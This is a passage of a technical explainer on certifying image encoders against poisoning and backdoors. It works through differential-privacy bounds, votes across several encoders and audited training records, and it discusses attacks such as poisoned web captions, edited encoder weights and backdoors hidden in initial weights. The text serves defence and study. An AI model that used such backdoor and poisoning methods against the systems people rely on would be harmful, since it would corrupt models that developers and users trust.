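$$\Pr[M(X) \in B] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in B] + \delta$$

A small ε means one example can barely change the odds of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method is to cap each example's gradient during training and add random noise. Google's language model VaultGemma, for example, was pretrained with differential privacy.

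A limit on what one example can reveal is also a limit on what one poisoned example can do. Ignoring δ, an attacker who changes k examples can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most exp(kε). Let p₁ be the probability, over the randomness in training, that the final model gives a photograph the likeliest label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. After the attack, p₁ is at least exp(−kε)p₁ and p₂ is at most exp(kε)p₂, so the likelier label stays ahead if

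$$p_1 > e^{2k\varepsilon}\, p_2$$

This rule requires p₁ to be about 55 times p₂ when ε is 2 and one example is changed. With only two labels, the likelier one needs a probability of just over 98%. With three changed examples, the number in Carlini and Terzis's smallest successful attack, the ratio rises to about 160,000. With 250 it is exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. To tolerate 250 changes at a realistic ratio of 1,000, the publisher would need an ε of about 0.014, which would require far more noise in training.

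*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a sharper test. It uses the whole privacy profile δ(ε), which lists the smallest δ that is valid for each ε, and certifies the label if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

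The two terms are lower bounds on the probabilities, after the attack, that the winning label appears and that the runner-up does not. If they add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead. Even for a procedure with one fixed ε and no δ, the test certifies every label that the simpler rule does and some that it misses. Suppose ε is 2, one example is changed, and the two labels have probabilities of 95% and 5%. The ratio is only 19, so the simpler rule fails, but each of the two terms is at least 0.63, so the test certifies the label. The profile also allows private training to be combined with noise on the test picture, so that one certificate covers both poisoned data and a trigger. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. The limits on trigger size are the same as for any other noise on the picture.

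The probabilities in these rules are over training runs. Estimating p₁ and p₂ requires training many models with fresh randomness and counting the labels they predict. The certified classifier is the majority vote of those models, but a developer who downloads an encoder has the result of only one training run.

Differential privacy still gives that developer a limited guarantee. Suppose that pretraining on clean data would misplace the photograph of the stop sign in one run out of 1,000. With ε at 2, one poisoned pair can raise that chance to at most 0.7%, and three can raise it to at most 40%. With four, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. The guarantee covers everything computed from the encoder, including the developer's classifier, so the publisher does not need to know the eventual task.

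Contrastive losses are also a problem here, because capping each example's gradient doesn't limit the effect of an example that enters the other examples' losses. A publisher could use a pretraining method that computes a separate loss for each image, such as reconstructing masked parts, or treat a whole batch as one unit.

### Several encoders and a vote

A developer who can't influence pretraining can still download encoders from several publishers, build a classifier on each and take a majority vote. The certificate is then stated in terms of poisoned encoders, not poisoned examples. If the attacker controls c encoders, the label is the same as it would have been with clean ones, provided that it leads the runner-up by at least 2c + 1 votes. A unanimous vote of three classifiers therefore tolerates one poisoned encoder, and a unanimous vote of five tolerates two.

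This combines with a certificate for the fine-tuning data. Suppose the developer's 100 voters are spread over five encoders, with 20 voters on each, and every voter has its own slice of labelled pictures. A bad encoder controls 20 votes and a changed fine-tuning example controls one, so the condition becomes

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2 \cdot 20\,c + 2k + 1$$

If all 100 agree, the label stays the same with one bad encoder and 29 changes to the fine-tuning data, or with two bad encoders and nine changes.

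The vote's protection doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. A yellow square of any size that works in only one encoder changes only that encoder's 20 votes, and the other encoders outvote it. The same is true of a photograph that somebody has poisoned in one encoder. Running five encoders takes much less compute than running 601. The main loss of accuracy comes from including weaker encoders to make up the number. Unlike the Platonic defence, which compares a suspect encoder with trusted ones, the vote doesn't require the developer to know which encoders are good.

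The vote does require that few of the encoders are bad, and taking them from separate publishers does not ensure that. An attacker who edits the weights of one company's encoder has no influence on another's, but one who posts pictures and captions on the web reaches every publisher who scrapes the same pages, and many publishers download the same lists of links. If one set of poisoned captions gets into the training data of all five encoders, c is 5 and the condition requires a lead of 201 from 100 voters, so the vote is no better than a single encoder.

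The birthday cakes are a possible example, since Huang and colleagues found patterns that worked on models from two different teams.

Encoders trained with different methods offer some independence. The text of poisoned captions can't affect an encoder such as DINOv2, which learns from images alone, although an attacker can poison that kind of pretraining too. A developer would do best to choose encoders that differ in publisher, data and method, and to treat c as a judgement, because it can't be calculated.

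### Records of how an encoder was trained

The certificates for pretraining all depend on how the publisher trained the encoder, including whether it split the data, capped the gradients or added noise. A developer can't tell this from the weights, and so has to trust the publisher unless there is some other way to check.

A verifiable training record would offer a guarantee without assuming a clean encoder. The publisher would save the weights at regular intervals and publish a cryptographic hash of each saved copy, of the data and of the random seed. An auditor could then pick a stretch of the run, repeat it from the saved weights on the stated data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If somebody altered the finished encoder, as in BadEncoder, the record would contain a change in the weights that training on the stated data doesn't reproduce.

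Checking the whole training run would take as much compute as the original training, which is more than 10,000 GPU-days for the CLIP network that trained for 18 days on 592 GPUs. Checking a random 1% would take about 107 GPU-days, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of catching a single tampered stretch. Repeated runs on GPUs also seldom give exactly the same numbers, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and an attacker might hide small alterations among them.

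The record must include the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden backdoor is in the random initial weights, so every stretch of the run would pass the audit. The publisher would need to generate the initial weights from a public source of randomness that it could not choose.

Such a record shows where the weights came from but not whether the data was clean, because a false caption, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, would still have a valid hash. If the publisher also released the data, outsiders could search it for poisoned examples, as Huang and colleagues did with Conceptual Captions.
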